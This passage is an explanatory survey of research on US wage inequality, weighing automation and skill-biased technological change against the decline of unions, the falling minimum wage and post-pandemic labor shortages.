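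Between the ages of 17 and 26, the younger cohort accumulated 54 percent more experience in professional jobs and 23 percent more in management than the older cohort had, with especially large gains among high scorers. By itself, this should have raised the estimated return to high scores, so it does not explain the fall. But the younger cohort also took longer to finish college. At 28, its graduates had spent less time in graduate jobs, which would have lowered the measured return.

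Ashworth, Hotz and colleagues (2021) address this problem with a model in which young men choose between school and work. The model allows that men who gained more schooling or experience may have been more able to begin with. They also find that the return to cognitive ability fell between the cohorts.

Deming's wage estimates cover only people with full-time jobs, so selection into employment could also bias them. A one-standard-deviation increase in cognitive skill raised the chance of full-time work by 6.8 percentage points in the older cohort and by slightly more in the younger one. This difference between cohorts is too small to account for much of the fall in wages.

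The international Survey of Adult Skills tests people of working age, which avoids the delay between test and wage. In its first round, people who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned about 28 percent more in the United States, compared with an average of 18 percent more across the participating countries. Cognitive skill was therefore still very well paid in America in the early 2010s, even if it had once been paid better. Using the 2022–23 round, Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz report in the OECD's *Employment Outlook* for 2026 that the wage gain linked to about three more years of schooling had fallen by 2.2 percentage points over a decade, to 15 percent, on average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These averages don't show whether the same happened in the United States.

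### Pay gaps that last

Lochner and colleagues also measure the return to skill without a test. They compare men with the same recorded characteristics but different wages, and see how much of the wage gap remains many years later. Luck and survey errors should have faded by then, so the remaining gap mostly reflects skill. Suppose the men who earned more in 1980 are still 20 log points ahead in 1988 but only 15 ahead in 1995. If their skills have not converged, the return to skill fell by a quarter between 1988 and 1995.

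In data on American men from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the survey that Danieli used, the return to unrecorded skill was fairly stable from 1970 to the mid-1980s. It then fell considerably until about 2000 and was stable again until 2012. The total fall is about as large as the fall in Deming's return, which halved among people with the same schooling. The two youth surveys provide only two snapshots, so they cannot show when the return fell between them.

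Wage inequality grew among men with the same schooling and experience. Lochner and colleagues attribute most of that growth to widening differences in the men's skills, which arose because individual careers became less predictable. Their method would classify a worker whose experience suddenly became obsolete as having lost skill, so their finding does not rule out a large role for new machines.

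The method assumes that a more skilled worker's lead does not systematically shrink or grow. Lochner and colleagues check this with memory tests of men aged 50 to 70, and find that changes in scores were unrelated to scores at least six years earlier. But memory scores have a correlation of only 0.07 with the part of pay that schooling and experience don't explain, so they reveal little about the skills that employers reward. A rent (pay above what the worker could earn elsewhere) that lasts for decades would also be measured as skill, though the results are similar when they allow for differences in pay between firms.

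### Social skill

Deming argues that employers increasingly pay for the ability to work with other people. In his model, colleagues are good at different tasks and can produce more if each specializes, but coordination uses up some of the gain. Social skill reduces that loss. When computers take over repetitive work, the remaining work is more varied and people's strengths differ more from task to task, so social skill is worth more.

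A one-standard-deviation increase in social skill was associated with 2.0 percent higher wages in the older cohort and 3.7 percent higher wages in the younger one. Its association with full-time employment grew more, from 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Moving to an occupation that ranked 10 percentiles higher in its need for social skill had no effect on a worker's pay in the older cohort but raised it by about 2.1 percent in the younger one. The pay gain from moving to a job that used more math was about half as large in the younger cohort as in the older one.

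The two surveys asked different questions about social skill. Deming measures it in the older cohort by how outgoing people said they were as adults and remembered being at age six, and in the younger cohort by two items from a personality questionnaire. As Lochner and colleagues point out, a better measure would raise the estimated return even if employers paid no more for the skill. Better measurement would explain the whole increase only if the share of the score that reflects real social skill more than tripled. That is a large improvement, but the older cohort's measure was weak because it relied partly on memories of early childhood. Swedish data with more consistent measures show a similar pattern, with rising returns to social and leadership skills and a modest fall in returns to cognitive skills.

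Even if the increase is real, it explains little of the college premium. If college graduates were a full standard deviation more sociable than high-school graduates, a 1.7-point increase in the return would add only 1.7 log points to the pay gap between them. Higher pay in jobs that need social skill could add more if college graduates hold most of those jobs.

### Did demand for cognitive work fall after 2000?

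*The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (Beaudry, Green and Sand, 2016) argues that demand for cognitive work began to fall around 2000, when the technology boom ended. Highly skilled workers then took less skilled jobs and displaced less educated people, some of whom left the labor force. On this account, graduates can keep earning much more than other workers even when demand for their skills is weak, because they push other workers' pay down too.

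The 2013 version of Beaudry and colleagues' model changes the standard model of skill-biased technological change by treating cognitive work as an investment that builds up a stock. This explains why demand for cognitive work might fall while technology keeps its value. Suppose a company wants 100 software systems, each of which takes one person a year to build, and a tenth of them need replacing every year. While the company builds 30 a year, it employs 30 people. Once it has all 100, it needs only 10 people to maintain the stock, so two thirds of the jobs disappear even though the software is as useful as before.

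In a related explanation, Castex and Dechter attribute the fall in the return to test scores to a difference in the growth rate of technology. Able people may learn new methods faster, which is less of an advantage when methods change slowly.

Deming replies that the weakness after 2000 was limited to science, technology, engineering and math jobs. Their share of US employment fell by 0.12 percentage points between 2000 and 2012, after rising by 1.33 points over the previous two decades. The share of all other cognitive jobs, such as management, teaching and nursing, rose by 2.87 points, which was faster than the 1.99-point rise in the 1990s even after allowing for the two extra years. Deming suggests that computers may have begun to replace some highly skilled workers, which would make the decline in technical jobs a case of automation. But employment shares also depend on the supply of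 workers, and a growing supply of graduates could fill more cognitive jobs even if employers' demand had stalled.

Researchers also disagree about when cognitive skill began to lose value. In the NBER's *The Value of Soft Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming dates its declining importance to the years since 2000, which would fit a reversal then. Lochner and colleagues find that most of the fall in the return to skill came earlier, while businesses were still buying computers rapidly. If their dates are right, the end of the technology boom cannot have started the fall.

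### Workers with two kinds of skill

A single measure of skill cannot describe someone who is good with their hands but poor at math. In two-skill assignment models, each worker has some cognitive and some manual skill, and jobs differ in how much of each they require. Competition between employers determines who gets which job, and a little more of either skill raises a worker's pay by the amount it adds to output in that job.

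Lindenlaub (2017), in *Sorting Multidimensional Types*, estimates such a model for the United States. Its main quantities are complementarities, which measure how much more a skill is worth in a job that requires a lot of it. Over two decades, the complementarity rose strongly for cognitive skill and fell for manual skill. In the paper's 2014 version, cognitive complementarity rose 15 percent during the 1990s and manual complementarity fell 41 percent.

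Pay gaps based on cognitive skill then widen and gaps based on manual skill shrink, which can lower wages in the middle of the distribution relative to both ends. Lindenlaub also finds that cognitive skill became more productive in general. In her simulations, these shifts in technology can account for the wage polarization and a significant part of the growth in US wage dispersion. But the model has no unions or minimum wage, so her estimates of technology's effect may include theirs.

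Stronger complementarity raises the reward for extra cognitive skill among highly skilled people and lowers it among the less skilled. The younger men in Hellerstein and colleagues' data roughly fit this pattern, since their wages are flat across low test scores and rise at higher ones. Young women do not fit it, because their wages level off among the highest scorers.

*Multidimensional Sorting* (Boerma, Ottolini and Tsyvinski, 2026) shows that better technology for one skill can change the pay of the other. Let *c* and *m* be a worker's cognitive and manual skill, and *C* and *M* a job's requirements for them, each measured from its average. Output is *cC* + *mM*. If the skills are independent and follow the same bell curve as the requirements, each worker starts in the job with *C* = *c* and *M* = *m*. One more unit of manual skill adds *M* to output and so raises pay by *M*.

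Now suppose new technology adds *c* + 0.2*cM* to output. The first term raises the pay of cognitive skill equally in every job, so nobody moves. The second makes cognitive skill more useful in jobs with high manual requirements. Workers with high cognitive skill move toward those jobs, and workers with low cognitive skill move away from them. To a close approximation, each worker ends up in a job with

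*M* = *m* + 0.1*c*

A unit of manual skill now pays 0.1 more than before for a worker with *c* = 1, and 0.1 less for a worker with *c* = −1. The technology caused this by changing who does which job, without changing what manual skill produces in any job.

Boerma and colleagues find the same effect in a simulation based on the earnings and occupations of US workers. When they raise the productivity of cognitive skill and leave that of manual skill unchanged, pay for cognitive skill rises for everyone, and most for the highly skilled. Pay for manual skill rises for workers with high cognitive skill and falls for those with low cognitive skill. The simulation shows how today's workforce would respond to such a change and does not estimate what caused past changes in wages. But it suggests that a fall in the pay of manual skill among less educated workers need not mean that machines took over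 manual tasks.

### When schooling pays more and scores pay less

The standard model of skill-biased technological change is consistent with much of this evidence. It predicts a higher return to scores through schooling, because high scorers more often become graduates, and that part of the return did rise. But it predicts no change in the return to scores among people with the same schooling, so the halving of that return needs another explanation.

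The results are harder to reconcile with the broader claim by Juhn, Murphy and Pierce that employers came to pay more for skill of every kind. If technology favored graduates, it must have favored something that college provides and the test does not measure, such as professional training. Colleges may also have become better at selecting able students, in which case some of the wage differences that scores used to explain would appear in the regressions as a return to schooling. But that would not change the combined return to schooling and scores, which fell for men.

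Automation can produce both trends. Machines that take over tasks from workers without degrees widen the pay gap between graduates and others, without making a high score more valuable within either group. If machines take over the part of a job where ability mattered, as Danieli proposes, a high score becomes less valuable. This would fit the flat stretch in the wages of low-scoring men. But the boom and bust described by Beaudry and colleagues would also lower the return to cognitive skill, even if machines replaced no one.

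Comparing how far the return fell in different occupations might distinguish the two accounts. If machines replaced skill in routine work, the return should have fallen most in routine jobs, and Danieli finds that it did. But Lochner and colleagues, using the same survey, find very similar long-run declines in routine, cognitive and social occupations. The tax records they use suggest a smaller decline in cognitive jobs than in routine ones since 1990, but the difference is not statistically significant.

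## Evidence from timing, minimum wages and unions

Lochner and colleagues estimate that the return to skill fell while businesses were rapidly buying computers. The growth in overall wage inequality also fits the technology explanation poorly, because most of it came before most workers had a computer. Some economists have concluded that weaker unions and a lower minimum wage explain more of that growth than technology does.

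### The jump in the early 1980s

David Card and John DiNardo set out the timing objection in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002). They pointed out that inequality jumped in the early 1980s and stabilized in the 1990s, although computers kept getting better and cheaper. The estimates in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages* (Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd, 2021) fit this pattern. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of men's wages grew by 21 log points from 1979 to 1988, but by less than 2 from 1988 to 2000. Over the same periods, the gap for women grew by 33 log points and then by less than 5.

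Card and DiNardo also argued that SBTC does not explain why women's pay caught up with men's, or why the return to college rose mainly among young workers. Card and Lemieux had already attributed the pattern among the young to the supply of graduates.

A one-time jump suggests a one-time cause, and the federal minimum wage was an obvious candidate because Congress left it at the same dollar amount from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose. Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008) find in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* that the real minimum wage by itself accounts for 71 percent of the variation in the 90/10 gap between 1973 and 2005.

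### The gap above the median

Autor, Katz and Kearney doubt that this close fit reflects cause and effect. In their simplest regressions, a fall of 10 log points in the real minimum wage is associated with a rise of 2.6 points in the 50/10 gap and 4.8 points in the 90/50 gap. When they add a time trend, the supply of graduates and unemployment, the rise in the 90/50 gap shrinks to 1 point but remains statistically significant. A minimum wage can hardly determine how much more a lawyer earns than a bus driver, so something else must have changed along with it. They suggest that changes in the labor market may themselves have put political pressure on Congress to let the real minimum wage fall.

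Autor, Katz and Kearney answer Card and DiNardo by looking at each half of the wage distribution separately. The 50/10 gap mostly stopped growing after 1987, but men's 90/50 gap grew by about 1 log point a year from 1980 to 2005, even after adjusting for changes in the makeup of the workforce. The upper half accounts for about 80 percent of the growth in men's 90/10 gap over those years. Men with postgraduate degrees gained 15 log points on high-school graduates from 1979 to 1988, 16 from 1988 to 1997, and 12 from 1997 to 2005.

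In the 1980s, the least skilled occupations' relative pay and share of jobs both fell. If a lower minimum wage had been the main reason for the fall in pay, we would expect employers to have hired more of these workers as they became cheaper.

This reply refutes the idea that rising inequality was a single episode, but it is weaker as evidence that technology was the cause. A steady rise of 1 log point a year fits any cause that changed steadily, including the decline of unions. Autor, Katz and Kearney still find that growth in demand for graduates slowed after 1992, and the minimum wage and unemployment explain only part of that slowdown.

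The data for the 1990s are not fully reliable either. After 1994, inequality among workers with the same education and age kept growing in the March version of the Current Population Survey but flattened in the monthly version. Lemieux attributes the difference to growing errors in the March answers. Autor, Katz and Kearney point to the 1994 redesign of the monthly survey, which made the earnings questions more complicated. The share of people who did not answer them rose from 15 percent in 1993 to 31 percent in 2001.

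### The minimum wage and the lower half

The real federal minimum wage fell by 30 log points, or about a quarter, between 1979 and 1988. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux estimated the effect by replacing the bottom of the 1988 wage distribution, up to the level of the 1979 minimum, with the bottom of the 1979 distribution. They attributed about 60 percent of the rise in the 50/10 gap to the lower minimum. Their method assumes that a minimum wage does not affect anyone who earns more than the minimum.

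In 1999, David Lee dropped that assumption and compared states, because the same federal minimum matters more where wages are low. In 1979 the legal minimum was at the 28th percentile of women's wages in Mississippi but only at the 5th in Alaska, even though Alaska had set its own minimum above the federal one. Lee concluded that the falling minimum explained the entire 1980s rise in the 50/10 gap, which measures inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution.

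Autor, Manning and Smith (2016), in *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to U.S. Wage Inequality*, found a flaw in Lee's method, which related the gap between low wages and a state's median to the gap between the minimum wage and the same median. If the survey overstates a state's median by 5 percent, both gaps look 5 points wider, and such errors produce a correlation between the gaps even if the minimum wage has no effect. They avoid the problem by using only the variation that comes from the legal minimum, which is not calculated from the median.

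They estimate that the fall in the real minimum wage explains much less of the rise in lower-half inequality in the 1980s, 30 to 40 percent. If the real minimum wage had been at its lowest level throughout the decade, the 50/10 gap would still have grown by 11 to 15 log points for women and about 2 for men.

Even this smaller effect is puzzling. Jobs at or below the minimum wage did not make up more than a tenth of men's paid hours in any year from 1979 to 2012, so the minimum could change the 10th percentile only by raising the pay of people slightly above it, which economists call a spillover. Employers may want to keep paying experienced staff a little more than new ones, for example. But some workers who earn exactly the minimum may report slightly more to the survey, which would look the same in the data. Autor, Manning and Smith cannot rule out that all the apparent spillovers are such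 reporting errors.

Fortin and colleagues suggest instead that spillovers really were larger in the 1980s, when the minimum fell far and stayed low. Later changes were smaller and often temporary, so firms had less reason to reorganize in response.

The minimum wage may also have affected the college premium, at least among the young. Autor, Katz and Kearney estimate that a 30-point fall in the minimum is associated with a premium about 10 log points higher for workers with less than ten years of experience. They find no clear effect for workers with twenty years or more.

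### Unions and the pay of non-union workers

Fortin and colleagues estimate the effects of unions and the minimum wage together. They divide the wage distribution into 58 narrow bands and estimate each person's probability of earning more than each of the cutoffs between them. The probability depends on schooling, experience, state and industry, on how close the cutoff is to the local minimum wage, and on the share of workers in the same state and industry who are unionized. They then calculate what the 1988 wage distribution would have been with the minimum wage and unionization rates of 1979.

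The decline of unions affects wages in two ways. Fewer people earn union wages, and non-union employers no longer have to pay as well to keep unions out (the threat effect). Where the unionization rate is 1 percentage point higher, non-union workers earn 0.11 to 0.15 percent more. Men's unionization rate fell from 34 percent in 1979 to 13 percent in 2017, which by these estimates would have lowered their average non-union pay by 2 to 3 percent.

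The table gives the results in log points, with spillovers and threat effects included.

| Pay gap | Workers | Years | Change | Due to minimum wage | Due to unions | Share due to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/10 | Men | 1979–1988 | +9.4 | +12.2 | −1.2 | 101% |
| 50/10 | Women | 1979–1988 | +24.6 | +18.8 | −0.7 | 74% |
| 90/50 | Men | 1979–1988 | +11.9 | +0.4 | +6.2 | 55% |
| 90/50 | Men | 1988–2000 | +9.0 | +0.1 | +3.7 | 43% |
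| 90/50 | Men | 2000–2017 | +12.1 | +0.1 | +2.4 | 21% |
| 90/50 | Women | 1979–1988 | +8.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 | 23% |
| 90/50 | Women | 1988–2000 | +8.7 | +0.2 | +1.0 | 14% |
| 90/50 | Women | 2000–2017 | +10.2 | +0.2 | +1.1 | 13% |

Over the whole period, changes in the minimum wage and unionization account for 53 percent of the rise in the standard deviation of men's log wages and 28 percent of the rise in women's. The decline of unions explains almost 40 percent of the growth in men's 90/50 gap, and about half of that comes from the threat effect.

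Few of the lowest-paid workers ever belonged to unions, so the decline of unions lowers pay most in the lower middle of the distribution. It widens the gap between the middle and the top and slightly narrows the gap between the middle and the bottom. Automation of routine work can produce much the same pattern, so it is hard to distinguish the two effects by the shape of the wage distribution.

The threat effect is the least certain part of these estimates. Fortin and colleagues lack a source of variation in union strength that is clearly independent of other influences on wages. They tried to use laws that weakened unions in Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin, but had too little data for a clear result. If robots or imports hit an industry in one state, its union membership and non-union wages may fall together, and the estimated threat effect would then include wage losses caused by the robots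 or imports. Controls for state and industry trends reduce this problem but do not remove it.

### The Economic Policy Institute's case against automation

Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens argue more broadly in EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* that automation is a weak explanation for wages since 1979, and that there is no basis for treating it as a significant one since the mid-1990s. Besides the institute's earlier evidence on occupations, they rely on the timing of the college premium, which grew by 1.00 percentage point a year from 1979 to 2000 but by only 0.13 from 2000 to 2019. Over the same two periods, annual growth in the gap between the 95th percentile and the median rose from 0.76 to 1.00 log point. They argue that a force that had almost stopped raising the college premium is unlikely to have widened that gap faster.

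They also look for signs of automation in investment data. The capital stock grew by 5.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2002 but by 1.7 percent a year from 2007 to 2016. For software, annual growth fell from 16.3 to 4.2 percent between the same periods.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of 500 groups weakens part of this case. Task displacement still explains much of the difference in wage growth between groups after they control for each group's exposure to declining unions and import competition, so automation is hard to dismiss for the period as a whole. But the comparison is between 1980 and 2016, so it does not show how much of the effect came after 2000. It also uses group averages, which leave out inequality within education groups. EPI attributes roughly 60 percent of the increase in wage inequality to this within-group component.

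The investment figures are weaker evidence against the automation explanation than they seem. Even when software grows more slowly, the total amount still increases, and in the task model each newly automated task can lower the relative pay of the people who did it. Inequality can therefore keep growing without automation speeding up, especially if new tasks go mainly to professionals.

Mishel and Bivens have a stronger case about the top half of the distribution since 2000. But their college premium leaves out people with postgraduate degrees, whose relative pay kept rising at least until 2005 and may explain part of the widening in wages there. This could support a version of SBTC in which new tools help the most educated, but not the automation explanation, because automation explains almost none of the postgraduates' gain over other graduates in Acemoglu and Restrepo's own simulation.

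However, unions and the minimum wage also explain little of the recent widening at the top of the wage distribution. Fortin and colleagues estimate that they account for only 21 percent of the growth in men's 90/50 gap from 2000 to 2017, and 13 percent of the growth in women's. Automation and these two institutions therefore leave most of the widening unexplained.

### Why the shares can exceed 100 percent

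The 53 percent that Fortin and colleagues attribute to institutions and the 50 to 70 percent that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to automation are shares of different kinds of inequality. Even shares of the same kind could add up to more than 100 percent, because automation and institutions each affect wages partly through the other.

Suppose a factory pays its union welders $30 an hour. Robots replace half of them, the union loses its leverage, and the remaining welders have to accept $24. They would still earn $30 if the factory had not brought in robots or if the union had kept its strength, so one economist attributes the whole $6 loss to automation and another attributes all of it to the decline of unions. Both calculations are correct, although the two shares add up to 200 percent of the loss.

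Workers' bargaining power also affects which jobs firms automate. High union wages, like other worker rents, encourage firms to automate, but a strong union may be able to delay automation or negotiate over how machines are used. In *New data suggest most of the growth in the wage gap* (Dizikes 2022), Acemoglu says that labor's bargaining power often influences the pace of automation. Equitable Growth adds that many employers have broken work into simpler pieces that are easier to outsource and automate, and that labor law influences these decisions.

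Technology can also weaken unions without replacing anyone. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Giovanni Violante argued in 2001 that a union's wage agreement shares income between its more and less skilled members. If new technology raises what skilled members could earn elsewhere, they have less reason to accept the agreement.

Acemoglu also told Dizikes that a large effect of automation leaves less for other factors to explain. That is true of causes that act separately from automation, but not of the part of the decline in unions that automation caused. The effects of the minimum wage and unions also overlap. When Fortin and colleagues consider changes in each separately, they attribute 11.7 log points of the change in men's 90/10 gap from 1979 to 2017 to the minimum wage and 8.8 to unions. When they consider both together, the total is 18.9 instead of 20.5, partly because both institutions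 protected some of the same workers.

### What should have happened after 2000

The standard SBTC account assumes that demand for graduates grows steadily, so it predicted that the college premium would keep climbing after 2000, but the premium barely rose. For the account to fit the data, demand for graduates must have grown about 46 percent more slowly from 1999 to 2017 than in the previous two decades, according to estimates by Autor, Goldin and Katz cited by EPI. This continued a slowdown that was already a problem for the theory in the 1990s.

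If automation raises the wage premium, the premium should grow more slowly when firms automate more slowly, so the fall in investment that Mishel and Bivens cite against automation fits the theory. The faster widening of wage gaps in the top half of the distribution after 2000 is harder to explain by automation.

Unions kept shrinking while many states raised their minimum wages, so the institutional explanation predicts that wage gaps would widen a little in the upper half of the distribution and narrow in the lower half. Men's 50/10 gap did narrow by 2.7 log points from 2000 to 2017, and Fortin and colleagues can attribute almost all of this to the two institutions. Women's 50/10 gap barely changed, although the same calculation predicts that it would narrow by 3.5 log points.

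### Low pay since the pandemic

The main studies of automation and institutions end in 2016 and 2017, before wage inequality unexpectedly fell. From January 2020 to September 2022, the real hourly wage at the 10th percentile rose by 6.4 percent, according to NBER's *Pandemic-Related Shifts in Low Wage Labor Markets*. Over the same months the median wage lost 0.7 percent of its purchasing power, and the 90th-percentile wage lost 2.7 percent. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, estimate that this compression reversed about a third of the growth in the 90/10 gap over the previous four decades. The college premium also fell.

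None of the usual technological or institutional explanations predicted this. Workers did not take tasks back from machines, and the supply of graduates did not suddenly jump. The share of workers in unions kept falling, and the federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25, although many states raised theirs. Automation theory conflicts least with the pay gains at the very bottom, because cleaning and serving food were never routine tasks, but it doesn't explain why pay for that work rose so fast.

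Autor, Dube and McGrew attribute the change to a shortage of workers, which forced employers to compete for them. Real pay for low-wage workers grew faster in states with tighter labor markets. Young workers without a college education became more likely to leave low-paying jobs, and the gains went mainly to people who changed employers. EPI reports that real pay at the 10th percentile fell by 2.1 percent in the five years after 2007, when jobs were scarce.

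This is good evidence that employers' power over wages had held down pay at the bottom. Most of the technological models leave out that power by assuming competitive markets. It is weaker evidence about the college premium. *Unexpected Compression*, from Markus' Academy, suggests that office workers may have received part of their compensation as flexible hours and work from home, which wage data do not record. Long Covid may also have reduced the supply of labor.

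The narrowing did not last in the upper half of the wage distribution. Between 2019 and 2024, real pay rose by about 15 percent at the 10th percentile, 6 percent at the median and 7 percent at the 90th, according to Dube, in *Inflation inequality meets wage compression*. Low-paid workers gained on everyone else, but the gap between the middle and the top was about as wide as before the pandemic. Roh and Wilmers (2026), in *Declining Inequality and Persistent Inequality Structures*, likewise find that pay rose in low-wage jobs while the structures of inequality persisted.

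Wage growth at the bottom has since stalled. *Rising Inequality at the Bottom* (O'Trakoun 2026) finds that weekly earnings of the lowest-paid tenth have grown more slowly than median earnings since 2023, in data through the third quarter of 2025. EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* reports that the real hourly wage at the 10th percentile fell to $14.56 in 2025. Most of the earlier gain remained, as that wage was still 15.0 percent above its 2019 level, compared with 7.4 percent at the 90th percentile.

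Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, reports in *The wage divide is widening again and AI may be to blame* (2025) that US salaries in low-wage jobs grew more slowly where AI could automate more of the work. It interprets this as an early effect of AI. But a weaker job market would also slow pay in low-wage jobs, and the comparison does not show that employers had automated the work.
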